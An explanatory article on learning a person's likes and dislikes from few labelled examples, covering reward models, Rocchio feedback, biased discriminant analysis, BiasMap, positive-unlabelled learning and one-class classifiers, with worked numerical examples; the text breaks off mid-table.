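# Learning a person's preferences from a few labelled examples, with likes and dislikes treated differently

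## What it means to learn a preference from a few labelled examples

Preference learning from labelled examples is the task of predicting what a person will like from a record of items they have approved or rejected. Search engines, recommendation services and developers of language models all face versions of this task, and each person usually supplies very few labels. Researchers in several fields have argued that approvals and rejections carry different kinds of information, so a method should not put both into the same formula with only the sign changed. Their reasons differ, and a small example helps to distinguish them.

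### One person and a hundred drafts

A program writes 100 draft replies to a customer's email for an employee to choose from. She approves three, rejects two and ignores the other 95. The three approved drafts are positive examples, items the person has marked as liked, relevant or acceptable. The two rejected drafts are negative examples, items she has marked as disliked, irrelevant or unacceptable. The other 95 are unlabelled examples. She may not have read them, and her opinion of them is unknown.

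To predict the person's verdict on a new draft from five marks, the program needs a way to compare drafts. It describes each draft by a list of numbers called features, such as its length, its warmth of tone and whether it offers a refund. With two features, each draft can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper; with fifty, it is a point in a fifty-dimensional feature space. The program treats drafts that are close together in this space as similar, so its predictions depend heavily on which features count. *Relevance feedback in image retrieval* (Zhou and Huang, 2003), a review of how image search systems learn from users' verdicts, gives the example of a white horse, whose picture may be closer to that of a white sheep than to that of a red horse unless the system discounts colour. Whether it should discount colour depends on what the user is looking for, which is what the system is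 trying to learn.

A classifier sorts points into classes, here drafts the employee would approve and drafts she would reject. A ranking only puts them in order. Ranking is easier because, as Zhou and Huang point out, the order of the irrelevant items doesn't matter as long as they all fall well below the few results the user sees. A ranking is enough if the employee wants a few good drafts to choose from. A program that sends replies without asking her needs a classifier, or at least a score below which it sends nothing.

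Developers of language models usually get their scores from a reward model, a model that learns from human judgements to score a system's outputs, and whose scores the system then learns to raise. The judgements are commonly pairwise comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, with no verdict on either alone. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, a method for fitting reward models to individual users, start from the standard Bradley–Terry formula. If the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that the person prefers answer 1 is

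σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another prompt score 1 and 0. Both gaps are one point, so the formula gives the preferred answer a probability of about 0.73 in each case. Yet the rejected answer to the first prompt scores 99 points higher than the preferred answer to the second. Nothing in the training data rules this out, because adding any constant to both scores for a prompt leaves every prediction unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show which of two answers is better without showing whether either is acceptable. The employee's five marks do show this, because each is a verdict on a single draft.

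### Why ordinary two-class training struggles

Ordinary classifier training treats the two classes symmetrically, so swapping the labels gives the same boundary with its sides reversed. The simplest such method averages the positive and negative examples separately, then assigns a new item to the class with the nearer average.

We can rate each draft from 0 to 10 for length and for warmth. The approved drafts are fairly short and fairly warm. One rejected draft is far too long and the other is very cold. The positive average is at length 4 and warmth 6, and the negative average is at length 7 and warmth 3. No draft is near the negative average, which describes a fairly long, fairly cool reply that the employee never saw and represents neither of the things she objected to. With these averages, the rule reduces to a score of warmth − length + 1, and it accepts any draft that scores above zero.

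| Draft | Length | Warmth | Score under the two-class rule | Distance from the positive average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Approved | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.0 |
| Approved | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Rejected, too long | 10 | 6 | −3 | 6.0 |
| Rejected, icy | 4 | 0 | −3 | 6.0 |
| New, a gushing one-liner | 0 | 10 | 11 | 5.7 |

The rule gets all five training examples right. But it gives the highest score in the whole space to a gushing one-liner unlike anything she approved, because that draft lies furthest from the negative side. The one-liner is almost as far from the approved drafts as the two drafts she rejected are.

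A better classifier would place its boundary more carefully, but five labels give it very little information. With fifty features, a flat boundary can split five points into likes and dislikes in all 2⁵ = 32 possible ways, barring unusual alignments. A perfect fit to her five labels is therefore no evidence that the program has found what she likes, since it would have fitted labels chosen by coin toss just as well. Image search had the same shortage of examples. Zhou and Huang put the usual number at fewer than 20 per round of feedback, compared with dozens to hundreds of features.

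The support vector machine is a popular classifier that places its boundary in the middle of the widest gap it can find between the two classes. Tao and Tang (2004), in *Random Sampling Based SVM for Relevance Feedback Image Retrieval*, give three reasons why it does poorly with few positive examples: it is unstable on small training sets, its boundary may be biased when negative examples greatly outnumber positive ones, and it overfits because the features far outnumber the examples. Counting the ninety-five ignored drafts as rejected would enlarge the training set but make the imbalance much worse, because a useless classifier that rejected everything would then be right on 97 drafts out of 100.

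These complaints come from the early 2000s, when a system had to work with crude measurements of colour and texture and often had only the current user's marks. The situation is somewhat better now. Xu and colleagues describe each answer by 4,096 numbers taken from a pretrained language model, and on one of their benchmarks a new user contributes only twelve labelled pairs. They still train with the Bradley–Terry formula, which treats winner and loser symmetrically, but they fit most of the reward model on many users together and learn only a small set of weights for the new user. So symmetric training can work with a few labels per person when most of the model has been learned from other people's labels, but the old difficulty remains for a system that has only one person's marks.

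### Three asymmetries

Likes and dislikes can differ in at least three ways: in the shape of the two classes, in how the labels were produced, and in the consequences of a mistake. Writers often don't separate these, but each could hold without the other two, and different families of methods depend on different ones.

*Small Sample Learning During Multimedia Retrieval Using BiasMap* (Zhou and Huang, 2001) opens with a line modelled on Tolstoy: "All positive examples are alike; each negative example is negative in its own way." In feature space, this means that liked items form a compact group while disliked ones may lie anywhere. If bad drafts come in ten kinds, two rejections can represent at most two of them, and the average of the two may represent none. Zhou and Huang built biased discriminant analysis on this assumption. The method is designed to weight the features so that positive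 examples lie close together and negative examples lie far from them, without requiring the negatives to resemble one another. One-class learning, which draws a boundary around a category using only or almost only examples of its members, also depends on the liked items being similar.

Whether a person's likes cluster tightly depends on the person and the features. If someone would send any draft that doesn't promise a refund, her dislikes are clustered and her likes are scattered, so a method that looks for one tight cluster of approved drafts would work badly for her.

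People mark some of what they like and leave most things unmarked. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) illustrates this with personalised advertising: a click is evidence of interest, but a user may also be interested in pages and ads they did not click. Similarly, medical records list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have. In the email case, suppose the employee would have approved 20 of the 100 drafts had she read them all. The 95 drafts she ignored would then include 17 that she would have approved, and a program that counts every ignored draft as a rejection would have nearly six false negatives for every positive example.

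Positive-unlabelled learning methods handle this situation by training a classifier on positive and unlabelled items, without confirmed negatives. They don't need to assume that liked items form a tighter group than disliked ones, but they do need some account of why some liked items were marked and others weren't. The reason may have little to do with taste. Bekker and Davis note that whether someone clicks on an ad depends partly on where it appears on the page. Similarly, an employee who stops reading after the tenth draft leaves the eleventh unmarked, whether or not they would have liked it. The reverse can also happen when a service's only button is "report a problem", so it collects dislikes and leaves likes unmarked.

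**Loss.** Accepting a bad item may be worse than missing a good one. Suppose sending a bad reply causes a loss A, withholding a good one causes a loss M, and the program gives a draft probability p of being good. The expected loss is (1 − p)A if the program sends the draft and pM if it withholds it, so it should send the draft only when p is greater than A / (A + M). This threshold is 0.5 when the losses are equal and 0.9 when a bad reply does nine times the harm of a missed good one. Two employees with identical tastes and identical marks could reasonably want different thresholds if one writes to friends and the other to people who are suing the company. Someone searching an archive for a lost contract would want a threshold below 0.5, because missing the contract would hurt her much more than seeing a few irrelevant results.

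Raising the threshold helps only if the probabilities are reliable, and with five labels they generally aren't. In the table, the gushing one-liner has the highest score, so a stricter cut-off would discard the three approved drafts before the one-liner. This is one reason to make the category itself cautious by looking for a conservative concept, a simple rule that covers the positive examples and as little else as possible. *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a post on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), has a related aim. It proposes a partial way to keep a system away from edge cases, where a learned concept may differ from human judgement, by comparing the system's behaviour with a "natural" distribution.

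The case for caution in that discussion rests mostly on argument. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, warns that when a system learns what to value from labelled data, mistakes could be "both dangerous and difficult to notice". In his example, a system wrongly accepts machines that imitate happy people because nobody had thought to label such machines as worthless. The example is hypothetical and gives no estimate of how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. The ratio A to M has to come from whoever bears the consequences.

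Some methods let the developer set the influence of approvals and rejections separately. The training procedure in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (2024) does this, doesn't require the two to be paired, and can learn from rejections alone. A developer might lower the weight on rejections because the rejected items are a patchy sample of everything bad, or raise it because bad outputs do serious harm. The right weight depends on which of these asymmetries applies.

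### From document search to reward models

Value learning is the attempt to infer from evidence what a person values, so that a system can act on it. LessWrong, which hosted much of the early alignment debate, traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" (2011). In that paper, an agent weighs many possible utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes) by their probability instead of starting with a single fixed one.

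Relevance feedback, in which a system shows results, the user marks them and the system tries again, began in document search in the 1960s. Zhou and Huang date its move into image search to the early and mid-1990s, and attribute its popularity there partly to the speed with which people can judge a picture, almost instantly, while a document takes time to read. Early image systems borrowed their formulas from text search and adjusted them by trial and error. By 2001, when biased discriminant analysis appeared, researchers were treating the problem as one of statistical learning, and the term "PU learning" came into use at about the same time. Between 2015 and 2019, people working on AI alignment also took up the question. Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, counted the choice of which photos to show a user as a case of learning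 what people value, and Soares compared a system that classifies outcomes by their value with one that recognises cats. The post *Communicating concepts in value learning* objected that existing proposals needed huge amounts of labelled data to pick out "good stuff", when humans learn concepts from far fewer examples. Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, then published a post-mortem on his own line of work, which had included a post on whether learning from a handful of examples could teach an AI right from wrong. Reward models became a common tool for training language models, and most of them pool everybody's comparisons into a single notion of a good answer. More recently, Xu and colleagues, among others, have tried to fit the score to one user at a time, which brings back the shortage of labels that image search had in the 1990s.

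## Grouping the liked items and keeping the disliked ones away

The oldest standard method for giving approvals and rejections different weights comes from document search. *Rocchio’s Formula*, an encyclopedia entry, credits it to Rocchio in 1971. The method describes each document by a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary, and treats the user's query as a very short document. Once the user has marked some results, the search engine replaces the query q with

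q′ = αq + β × (average of the relevant documents) − γ × (average of the irrelevant documents)

and searches again. Yannakoudakis (2018), in *Relevance Feedback and Query Expansion*, a set of university lecture slides, suggests α = 1.0, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.15, which gives the rejected documents a fifth of the weight of the approved ones.

The slides include the query "plane fuel", which misses documents that say "jet" instead. Suppose the user approves two documents and rejects one about toy planes. The first three rows below contain word counts, and the last two show the new query for two values of γ.

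| | plane | fuel | jet | toy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original query | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two approved documents | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The rejected document | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| New query, γ = 0.15 | 1.45 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| New query, γ = 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

The new query contains "jet", which the user never typed. The arithmetic gives "toy" a weight of −0.6, but the usual practice is to reset negative weights to zero. The rejection can therefore weaken words already in the query, but it can't make the engine avoid toys. In the last row, where the weights are equal, a single rejected page nearly deletes "plane" from a query about planes. This will happen often, because the engine found the rejected page with the same query, so it shares words with the pages the user wants.

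According to Yannakoudakis, positive feedback is much more valuable than negative, and most systems set γ, the weight on disliked documents, below β, the weight on liked ones, or even to zero. In the theory behind the formula, the weights are equal. If the user had marked every document in the collection and the engine compared documents by cosine similarity, the best query would be the average of the liked documents minus the average of the disliked ones. Lowering γ is a practical correction for having only a few marks, and the value 0.15 is a rule of thumb.

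For image search, the formula's more basic limitation is that it moves the centre of the search but doesn't change how the system measures distance from that centre. Someone who marks a white horse, a brown horse and a black horse as relevant has shown that colour doesn't matter. Averaging the three gives a middling colour, and the system then ranks pictures partly by how close they come to it. To do better, the system has to detect that the liked pictures vary a lot in colour but little in shape, and give shape more weight.

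### Why the standard discriminant methods don't fit

Zhou and Huang (2000), in *Generalized relevance feedback scheme for image retrieval*, proposed a way to learn those weights from both likes and dislikes. They developed it further in the 2001 BiasMap paper. They treat the task as (1+x)-class learning, in which the user cares about one class and everything else comes from an unknown number x of other classes. A person looking for horses may reject a beach, a bus and a bowl of fruit, which have nothing in common except that they aren't horses.

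Fisher discriminant analysis was the obvious statistical tool. It looks for a direction in feature space (a weighted combination of the features) that separates two classes. It maximises the squared distance between the two class averages, divided by the scatter of each class (the sum of squared distances from its own average). Since the scatter of the rejected items is in the denominator, a direction scores well only if those items lie close together along it. The beach, the bus and the fruit would therefore have to resemble one another. Tao, Tang and colleagues (2006) call this a severe limitation in *Direct Kernel Biased Discriminant Analysis*.

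Multiple discriminant analysis extends Fisher's method to more than two classes, so a developer could make every rejected item its own class, and the rejected items would not have to cluster. But the numerator now measures how far each class lies from the average of all the items, so the method also rewards separating rejected items from one another, even two pictures of the same beach.

In a small example, four liked items lie tightly around zero on two features, with the same small scatter on each. Four rejected items all have the value 4 on the first feature, and on the second, two have the value 3 and two have −3. The first feature separates likes from dislikes better, because every rejected item is 4 away from the likes instead of 3. But the overall average is 2 on the first feature and 0 on the second, so the numerator is 4 × 2² + 4 × 2² = 32 on the first and 4 × 3² = 36 on the second.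 Multiple discriminant analysis therefore scores the second feature higher, only because it spreads the rejected items out.

### The biased ratio

Biased discriminant analysis measures everything from the average of the liked items. Let x₁, x₂, … be the positive examples, m their average, and y₁, y₂, … the negative examples. The method computes two scatter matrices:

P = Σ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ

N = Σ (yⱼ − m)(yⱼ − m)ᵀ

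For a direction w of length 1, wᵀPw is the sum of squared distances from the positive examples to m along that direction, and wᵀNw is the same sum for the negative examples. The method looks for the w that maximises

wᵀNw / wᵀPw.

In the case above, the numerator is 64 on the first feature and 36 on the second, so the method makes the right choice. The negatives can be clustered or scattered, because the method uses only their distance from m.

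Standard software can find the best direction directly. At a maximum, the derivative of the ratio is zero, which gives the generalised eigenvalue problem Nw = λPw, where λ is the value of the ratio. The software returns several directions, each with its own λ, and the direction with the largest λ separates best. With enough features, there can be as many useful directions as there are rejected items, whereas Fisher's method gives only one direction for two classes.

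Suppose a person likes the items (0.1, 2), (−0.1, −2), (0.1, −2) and (−0.1, 2), and rejects (3, 0.5), (−3, −0.5), (3, −0.5) and (−3, 0.5). The liked items all lie near zero on the first feature and vary widely on the second.

| | First feature | Second feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scatter of the positives | 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 | 4 × 2² = 16 |
| Scatter of the negatives around the positive average | 4 × 3² = 36 | 4 × 0.5² = 1 |
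| Biased ratio | 900 | 0.0625 |

Both classes have their average at (0, 0), so Fisher's numerator is zero in every direction and the method has no basis for choosing one. Assigning items to the nearer average fails for the same reason. The biased ratio selects the first feature. Multiple discriminant analysis would too, but only because the overall average happens to coincide with the positive one. Unlike in ordinary two-class training, swapping the labels changes the answer. The ratios become about 0.001 and 16, so the biased ratio selects the second feature.

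Discriminant analysis normally keeps only the best directions. Zhou and Huang also weight the directions, scaling each by √λ, so that those that separate the classes better count for more in the final distance. If V is the matrix of directions and Λ holds the values of λ, the transform is A = VΛ^(1/2), and an item z moves to Aᵀz. In the example, with directions of length 1, the transform multiplies the first feature by √900 = 30 and the second by √0.0625 = 0.25.

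| Item | Position | Distance from the positive average, before | Distance after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liked | (0.1, 2) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Rejected | (3, 0.5) | 3.0 | 90.0 |
| New item A | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 30.0 |
| New item B | (0, 6) | 6.0 | 1.5 |

Before the transform, item A would rank ahead of everything the person liked. Afterwards it ranks well below item B, which is three times as far out on the second feature as the furthest liked item. This is what the person wants if the second feature is colour. But if it is the length of an email, four liked items between −2 and 2 are poor evidence that a length of 6 would be fine.

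Squaring the distances creates another weakness. Suppose that, on one feature, three of four rejected items are exactly at the positive average and the fourth is 20 away. On a second feature, all four are 9 away. The negative scatter is 400 on the first feature and 324 on the second. If the positives are equally spread out on both, biased discriminant analysis ranks the first feature higher, even though it doesn't separate three of the four rejected items from the positive average.

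### Deciding how far to trust each kind of label

A ratio of 900 is a strong conclusion to draw from eight items. Zhou and Huang therefore blend each scatter matrix with a neutral one that treats all directions alike. With d features,

P_μ = (1 − μ)P + (μ/d) tr(P) I

N_γ = (1 − γ)N + (γ/d) tr(N) I

where I is the identity matrix and tr, the trace, adds up the scatter over all the features. Both μ and γ run from 0 to 1. Raising μ reduces the influence of the shape of the liked group, which is a form of regularisation (deliberately damping a fit to limited data). Raising γ discounts the rejections. This γ works in the opposite direction to Rocchio's, where a higher value gives rejections more influence.

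The four extreme settings give different methods, with these ratios in the eight-item example:

| μ | γ | First feature | Second feature | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 900 | 0.0625 | Full biased discriminant analysis |
| 0 | 1 | 462.5 | 1.16 | Draws the liked items together and ignores where the rejected ones lie |
| 1 | 0 | 4.49 | 0.125 | Pushes the rejected items away and ignores the shape of the liked group |
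| 1 | 1 | 2.31 | 2.31 | Leaves the original feature space unchanged, apart from its scale |

With γ = 1 the method uses only liked items, as one-class support vector machines do. The settings in between matter more in practice, and small changes can have large effects. With γ = 0, raising μ from 0 to 0.1 cuts the first ratio from 900 to about 43. The ratio was so high mostly because the four liked items happened to fall within 0.1 of their average, and a fifth might not have. The second ratio barely changes. Zhou and Huang describe the aim as trading some generalisation for robustness when the training sample is small. The formulas don't determine μ and γ, and a user who has marked ten pictures hasn't supplied enough data to choose them.

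### The kernel version and the search loop

The method so far can only rotate and stretch the feature space. BiasMap, the kernel version, can also bend it. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two items. The common Gaussian kernel is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / s²),

which equals 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width s. In the usual description, the kernel maps items into a new space with a very large or even infinite number of dimensions, and biased discriminant analysis then runs in that space. The computation is more modest. Each item gets a new list of features, namely its similarity to every item the user has marked, and the system solves the same eigenvalue problem with these lists. Ten marks give ten features, however many the original description had.

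A search with BiasMap goes as follows.

1. The user picks a query picture, and the system shows the pictures nearest to it in the original feature space.
2. The user marks some of them as relevant and some as irrelevant.
3. The system computes the similarity between every pair of marked pictures.
4. It solves the regularised eigenvalue problem, keeps the directions with the largest λ and stretches each by √λ.
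5. It places every picture in the collection in the stretched space and shows the ones nearest to the average of the liked pictures.
6. The user marks some of the new results, and the system returns to step 3 with all the marks so far.

The loop produces only a ranking, so a program that acted without asking the user would still need a separate cut-off. The loop also influences which rejections the system receives, because a user can only reject pictures the system has shown, and after the first round those are mostly near misses. Zhou and Huang acknowledge that the marked examples, especially the negative ones, don't represent the true distributions.

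### How well it worked

Zhou and Huang compared their methods with the best methods of the time in experiments they call extensive. Tao and colleagues say the kernel version did much better than the linear one.

Tao and colleagues ran their own comparison on 10,800 photographs from COREL, a picture library. They sorted the photographs by hand into 80 concept groups instead of using the library's folders, because many similar pictures were in different folders and some folders mixed unrelated ones. A computer simulated the user, giving nine rounds of feedback for each of 300 query pictures. In each round, it went through the top 48 results and marked the first five from the query's group as positive and the first five from other groups as negative.

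The main measure was precision, the share of the top results that belong to the right group. For the top ten results, the original linear method took seven rounds to reach 90 per cent precision, and an ordinary, symmetric support vector machine took more than nine. A modified linear version passed 90 per cent after four rounds. The kernel version and its modified form both passed it after three and improved little after that.

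The asymmetric methods did better in these results, but the test conditions favoured them. The simulated user never made a mistake, and the researchers chose the kernel widths that performed best for each method, including the support vector machine. More importantly, the simulated user always wanted exactly one of 80 groups and the negatives came from the other 79, which builds the (1+x)-class assumption into the test. The experiment is good evidence that biased discriminant analysis beats a symmetric classifier when a person's likes form one concept, but it can't show how often that is the case.

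### Too few examples to measure the scatter

The modified versions in that comparison address a problem with the denominator. With p liked items, P can measure scatter in at most p − 1 independent directions, because the deviations from their average sum to zero. Five liked pictures with fifty features therefore don't differ at all in at least 46 independent directions. P is then singular, meaning it has no inverse, and the ratio is infinite in any of those directions where a rejected picture differs from the average. Nearly all of these perfect agreements occur only because there are just five pictures.

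At five likes per round, a system with fifty features would need eleven rounds before P could have an inverse. Tao and colleagues used several hundred features and collected only about 45 likes in a whole search, so their P could never have one. Setting μ above zero keeps the ratio finite, but they argue that this isn't optimal and can still leave the problem ill-posed.

Their alternative, direct kernel biased discriminant analysis, takes the two matrices in the opposite order. It first finds the directions in which the rejected items differ from the positive average and discards the rest. There are no more of these directions than rejected items. Among them, it then picks the directions along which the positive items are least scattered. To avoid dividing by zero, it uses a modified criterion with the sum of both scatters in the denominator, which turns a ratio r into r/(1 + r). The order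 of the directions stays the same, but the highest possible score is 1 instead of infinity. In the eight-item example, 900 becomes 0.999 and 0.0625 becomes 0.059. An incremental version, which updates the earlier calculation after each round instead of starting again, cut the running time of the whole experiment from 11 hours to 9 with almost the same precision.

Five rejected pictures can span at most five directions, so in the first round the repaired method discards hundreds of others just because those pictures didn't happen to vary in them. Later researchers objected that the discarded directions can contain information that separates the classes. Among the remaining directions, the method still favours those where the few liked items agree most closely, and some of that agreement is due to chance.

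### When the likes don't form a single cloud

Biased discriminant analysis summarises everything a person likes by one average and one scatter matrix. This works well if the liked items form a single oval cloud, as they would under a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. *Nonparametric discriminant analysis in relevance feedback for content-based image retrieval* objects that liked pictures may not be distributed this way. The kernel version can handle other shapes, but someone has to choose the kernel and its width, which is hard to do while a user waits for the next page of results. Tao and colleagues leave this choice open, but suggest testing each candidate width by training on all the marked pictures but one and checking the prediction for the one left out. In *Nonlinear variants of biased discriminants for interactive image retrieval*, Zhou, Garg and Huang propose choosing the kernel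 by a numerical criterion they call kernel partial alignment.

Generalised biased discriminant analysis, from 2012, is meant to avoid the Gaussian assumption without using a kernel. It replaces the distance between the rejected items and the positive average with the gaps between liked items and their nearest rejected neighbours, so the overall shape of the liked group matters less. It subtracts the positive scatter instead of dividing by it, so a singular matrix causes no problem. A further term keeps liked items that start out close together close after the transform. In tests on 10,763 COREL pictures with a simulated user, 83.4 per cent of the top 20 results were correct after nine rounds, compared with 78.3 per cent for the original method and 71.5 per cent for a support vector machine. Its developers chose the weight of the further term by its performance on the same collection, which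 probably inflated the result. They changed three things at once, so the gain doesn't show how much accuracy the original method had lost by assuming that liked items form a single cloud. Wang, Han and colleagues have since combined biased discriminant analysis with feature line embedding, a technique that uses the lines through pairs of examples as well as the examples themselves.

Hoi and Lyu (2004) challenge the (1+x)-class picture more directly in *Group-based Relevance Feedback with Support Vector Machine Ensembles*. They argue that in real searches it is more reasonable to assume several positive classes and one negative class, which is nearly the reverse. Other researchers kept a single liked group and modelled each kind of negative separately.

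Suppose the employee who chooses email replies approves four, with 1, 2, 8 and 9 paragraphs, and rejects two with 5 paragraphs each. She likes short and long replies but not medium ones. The average length of her likes is 5 paragraphs, the same length she rejected. The positive scatter is 16 + 9 + 9 + 16 = 50 and the negative scatter is 0, so the biased ratio for length is 0. If length is the program's only feature, it has learned nothing. If it ranked replies by their distance from the average length of her likes, it would put the five-paragraph ones first.

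Group biased discriminant analysis gives each group of likes its own average, here 1.5 and 8.5 paragraphs. The positive scatter around these averages is only 1. Each rejected reply is 3.5 paragraphs from both averages, so the negative scatter, summed over both groups, is 4 × 3.5² = 49. The ratio of negative to positive scatter rises from 0 to 49, and the program can rank new replies by their distance from the nearer average.

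BiasMap can solve the same problem without knowing the groups. With a Gaussian kernel of width s = 2, one of its features is a reply's similarity to a five-paragraph reply. The rejected replies score 1 on this feature and the approved ones score between 0.02 and 0.11, which gives a biased ratio of about 232. All four likes share the property of being unlike the replies she rejected, but an 80-paragraph reply has this property too. It scores 0, which is about 0.06 from the average score of her likes and almost as close to it as the scores of the replies she approved.

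The evidence from image retrieval that likes often form several groups is mostly indirect. In the tests by Tao and colleagues, the kernel methods beat the linear ones, which suggests that even pictures of a single concept didn't form a simple cloud when the system described them by colour and texture. That result reflects the features as much as people's tastes. White horses and brown horses form two groups only if the system uses colour, and better features might merge them. It isn't obvious that any features would merge the quick note and the thorough letter, since the employee may like them for different reasons.

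Allowing for groups also leaves fewer examples for each one. The email example has two approvals per group, and a method that gave every approved reply its own group would find a positive scatter of zero and fit any set of likes perfectly. Four approvals aren't enough to tell whether the employee has two tastes or one broad taste with a gap where nobody happened to write a draft. Her two rejections in the middle settle the question, so the negative examples matter more here than they would for a single tight group. A search interface can also ask people to sort what they like into piles, but this takes more effort from users who, as Yannakoudakis notes, are already reluctant to give feedback.

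## Learning from liked examples alone

Because users are reluctant to give feedback, a system may have only liked examples. An employee might send in three old replies that she was happy with, or use a service that has a "save" button but no "dislike" button. Classical one-class learning methods search for a small region of feature space that contains such examples.

### Drawing a small region around the likes

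Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, use a sphere. They want a description that covers all the examples and includes no superfluous space. Their method, SVDD for short, looks for the centre a and radius R that minimise

R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here xᵢ is a liked item, and ξᵢ is the amount by which its squared distance from the centre exceeds R². The constant C sets the penalty for leaving a liked item outside the sphere. When C is high, the sphere contains every like, but lowering C lets it shrink by leaving out an unusual one.

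The three email drafts the employee approved have lengths 3, 4 and 5, and all have warmth 6. The smallest circle around them is centred at length 4 and warmth 6 and has radius 1. The gushing one-liner that the two-class rule scored highest is 5.7 from this centre, so SVDD rejects it. SVDD also rejects a draft with length 4 and warmth 7.5, which the employee might well have liked.

Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, state the problem in terms of probability. They look for a simple region that a new item from the same source as the examples will miss with a probability of at most ν (the Greek letter nu), which the developer sets between 0 and 1. Their one-class support vector machine uses a kernel to map each item x to a point φ(x) in a new space, then separates the mapped likes from the origin with a flat boundary. With n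 likes, it minimises

½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

and accepts a new item x if w·φ(x) ≥ ρ. The left-hand side of this test works out as Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), a weighted sum of the new item's similarities to the likes. The weights αᵢ add up to 1 and none can exceed 1/(νn).

Because of this cap, at most νn likes can fall outside the boundary, since each one outside gets the maximum weight and the weights must total 1. Only the likes with non-zero weights, called support vectors, determine the boundary. There must be at least νn of them for the weights to total 1. With 20 likes and ν = 0.1, at most two likes fall outside and at least two are support vectors. With three likes, any ν below 1/3 keeps all three inside.

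With the Gaussian kernel, SVDD and the one-class support vector machine give the same region if C = 1/(νn). Every item has a similarity of 1 to itself, so all the mapped items lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin. The one-class support vector machine can therefore use a flat boundary to cut off any part of that sphere that SVDD can enclose in a ball.

The kernel width s still matters a great deal. Suppose the program must accept all three approved drafts. With s = 2, a draft of length 3.5 and warmth 6 scores 0.75, above the threshold of 0.68, so the program accepts it. With s = 0.5, the same draft scores 0.24, below the threshold of 0.34, so the program rejects it, even though it lies exactly halfway between two approved drafts. At this width, the program accepts only drafts in a separate small region around each like. Both widths fit the three likes, so more evidence is needed to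 choose between them.

Likes alone can generally show how many good items a method misses, but not how many bad ones it accepts. In *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, Tax and Duin (2001) address this by generating artificial items spread evenly around the likes. The share that the classifier accepts measures how much space it covers. But a program that writes emails doesn't produce drafts spread evenly over feature space, so a classifier that covers little space could still accept many of the program's bad drafts. In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, Joshua Tenenbaum makes a similar point about methods that estimate the density of examples at each point and accept any item above a density threshold. The right threshold may differ by many orders of magnitude between concepts, and he argues that setting it properly requires negative examples.

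Even the limit on missed good items is unreliable with few examples. Suppose the lengths of the three approved drafts are independent draws from the lengths she would accept. A fourth acceptable draft is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in length, so the chance that it is shorter or longer than all the others is 2/4. With n likes the chance is 2/(n + 1), which falls to 10 per cent only at 19 likes. A boundary that fits tightly around three approved drafts will therefore reject about half of the good ones on length alone, even if the developer has set ν to 0.1.

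### Adding a few rejections

SVDD can also use negative examples to tighten the sphere. For each rejected item yⱼ, it adds the condition

‖yⱼ − a‖² ≥ R² − ξⱼ,

with a separate price for breaking it. The two drafts that the employee rejected are both 6 away from the centre of the circle, so they already meet this condition and have no effect. In biased discriminant analysis, by contrast, the most distant rejections have the most influence.

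A rejection inside the circle does change the boundary. Suppose the employee rejects a draft with length 4 and warmth 6.8, and the penalties for breaking conditions are high enough that the method satisfies all of them. The smallest circle that contains the three likes and keeps this draft out of its interior has its centre at warmth 5.775 and a radius of 1.025. The boundary moves inward from 7 to 6.8 on the warm side and outward from 5 to 4.75 on the cold side, so the program now accepts a draft with warmth 4.8 that it would previously have rejected. She has given no sign that she likes colder emails, and the cold side moved only because the region has to be a circle.

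Sometimes no circle can contain all the approved drafts and exclude all the rejected ones. If the employee rejects a draft with length 4.5 and warmth 6, any circle that contains the approved drafts on either side of it also contains the rejected one. The two penalties then determine whether the method excludes an approved draft or includes the rejected one. A kernel can bend the boundary around the rejected draft, but with so few examples there are many ways to bend it.

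Deep versions learn the feature space as well as the boundary. Deep SVDD trains a neural network to place examples close to a fixed point c. Ruff and colleagues extended it in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) to a method they call Deep SAD, which can also use a few labelled examples of either kind. If d is an item's distance from c after it has passed through the network, Deep SAD minimises

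(1/(n + m)) Σ dᵢ² + (η/(n + m)) Σ (dⱼ²)^(yⱼ)

plus a penalty on large network weights. The first sum covers n unlabelled items and the second covers m labelled ones, with yⱼ = 1 for a liked item and −1 for a disliked one. The constant η sets the influence of the labels. A liked item therefore costs d² and a disliked item costs 1/d², so training pulls likes towards c and pushes dislikes away in any direction. The dislikes don't have to resemble one another.

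*Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that hypersphere classification, a modified loss, significantly improves on Deep SAD. The method treats a function that falls with distance d from the centre as the probability that an item belongs to the category, then trains the network as an ordinary classifier. If that function is e^(−d²), the losses before weighting are as follows.

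| Squared distance from the centre | Liked item, either method | Disliked item, Deep SAD | Disliked item, hypersphere classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
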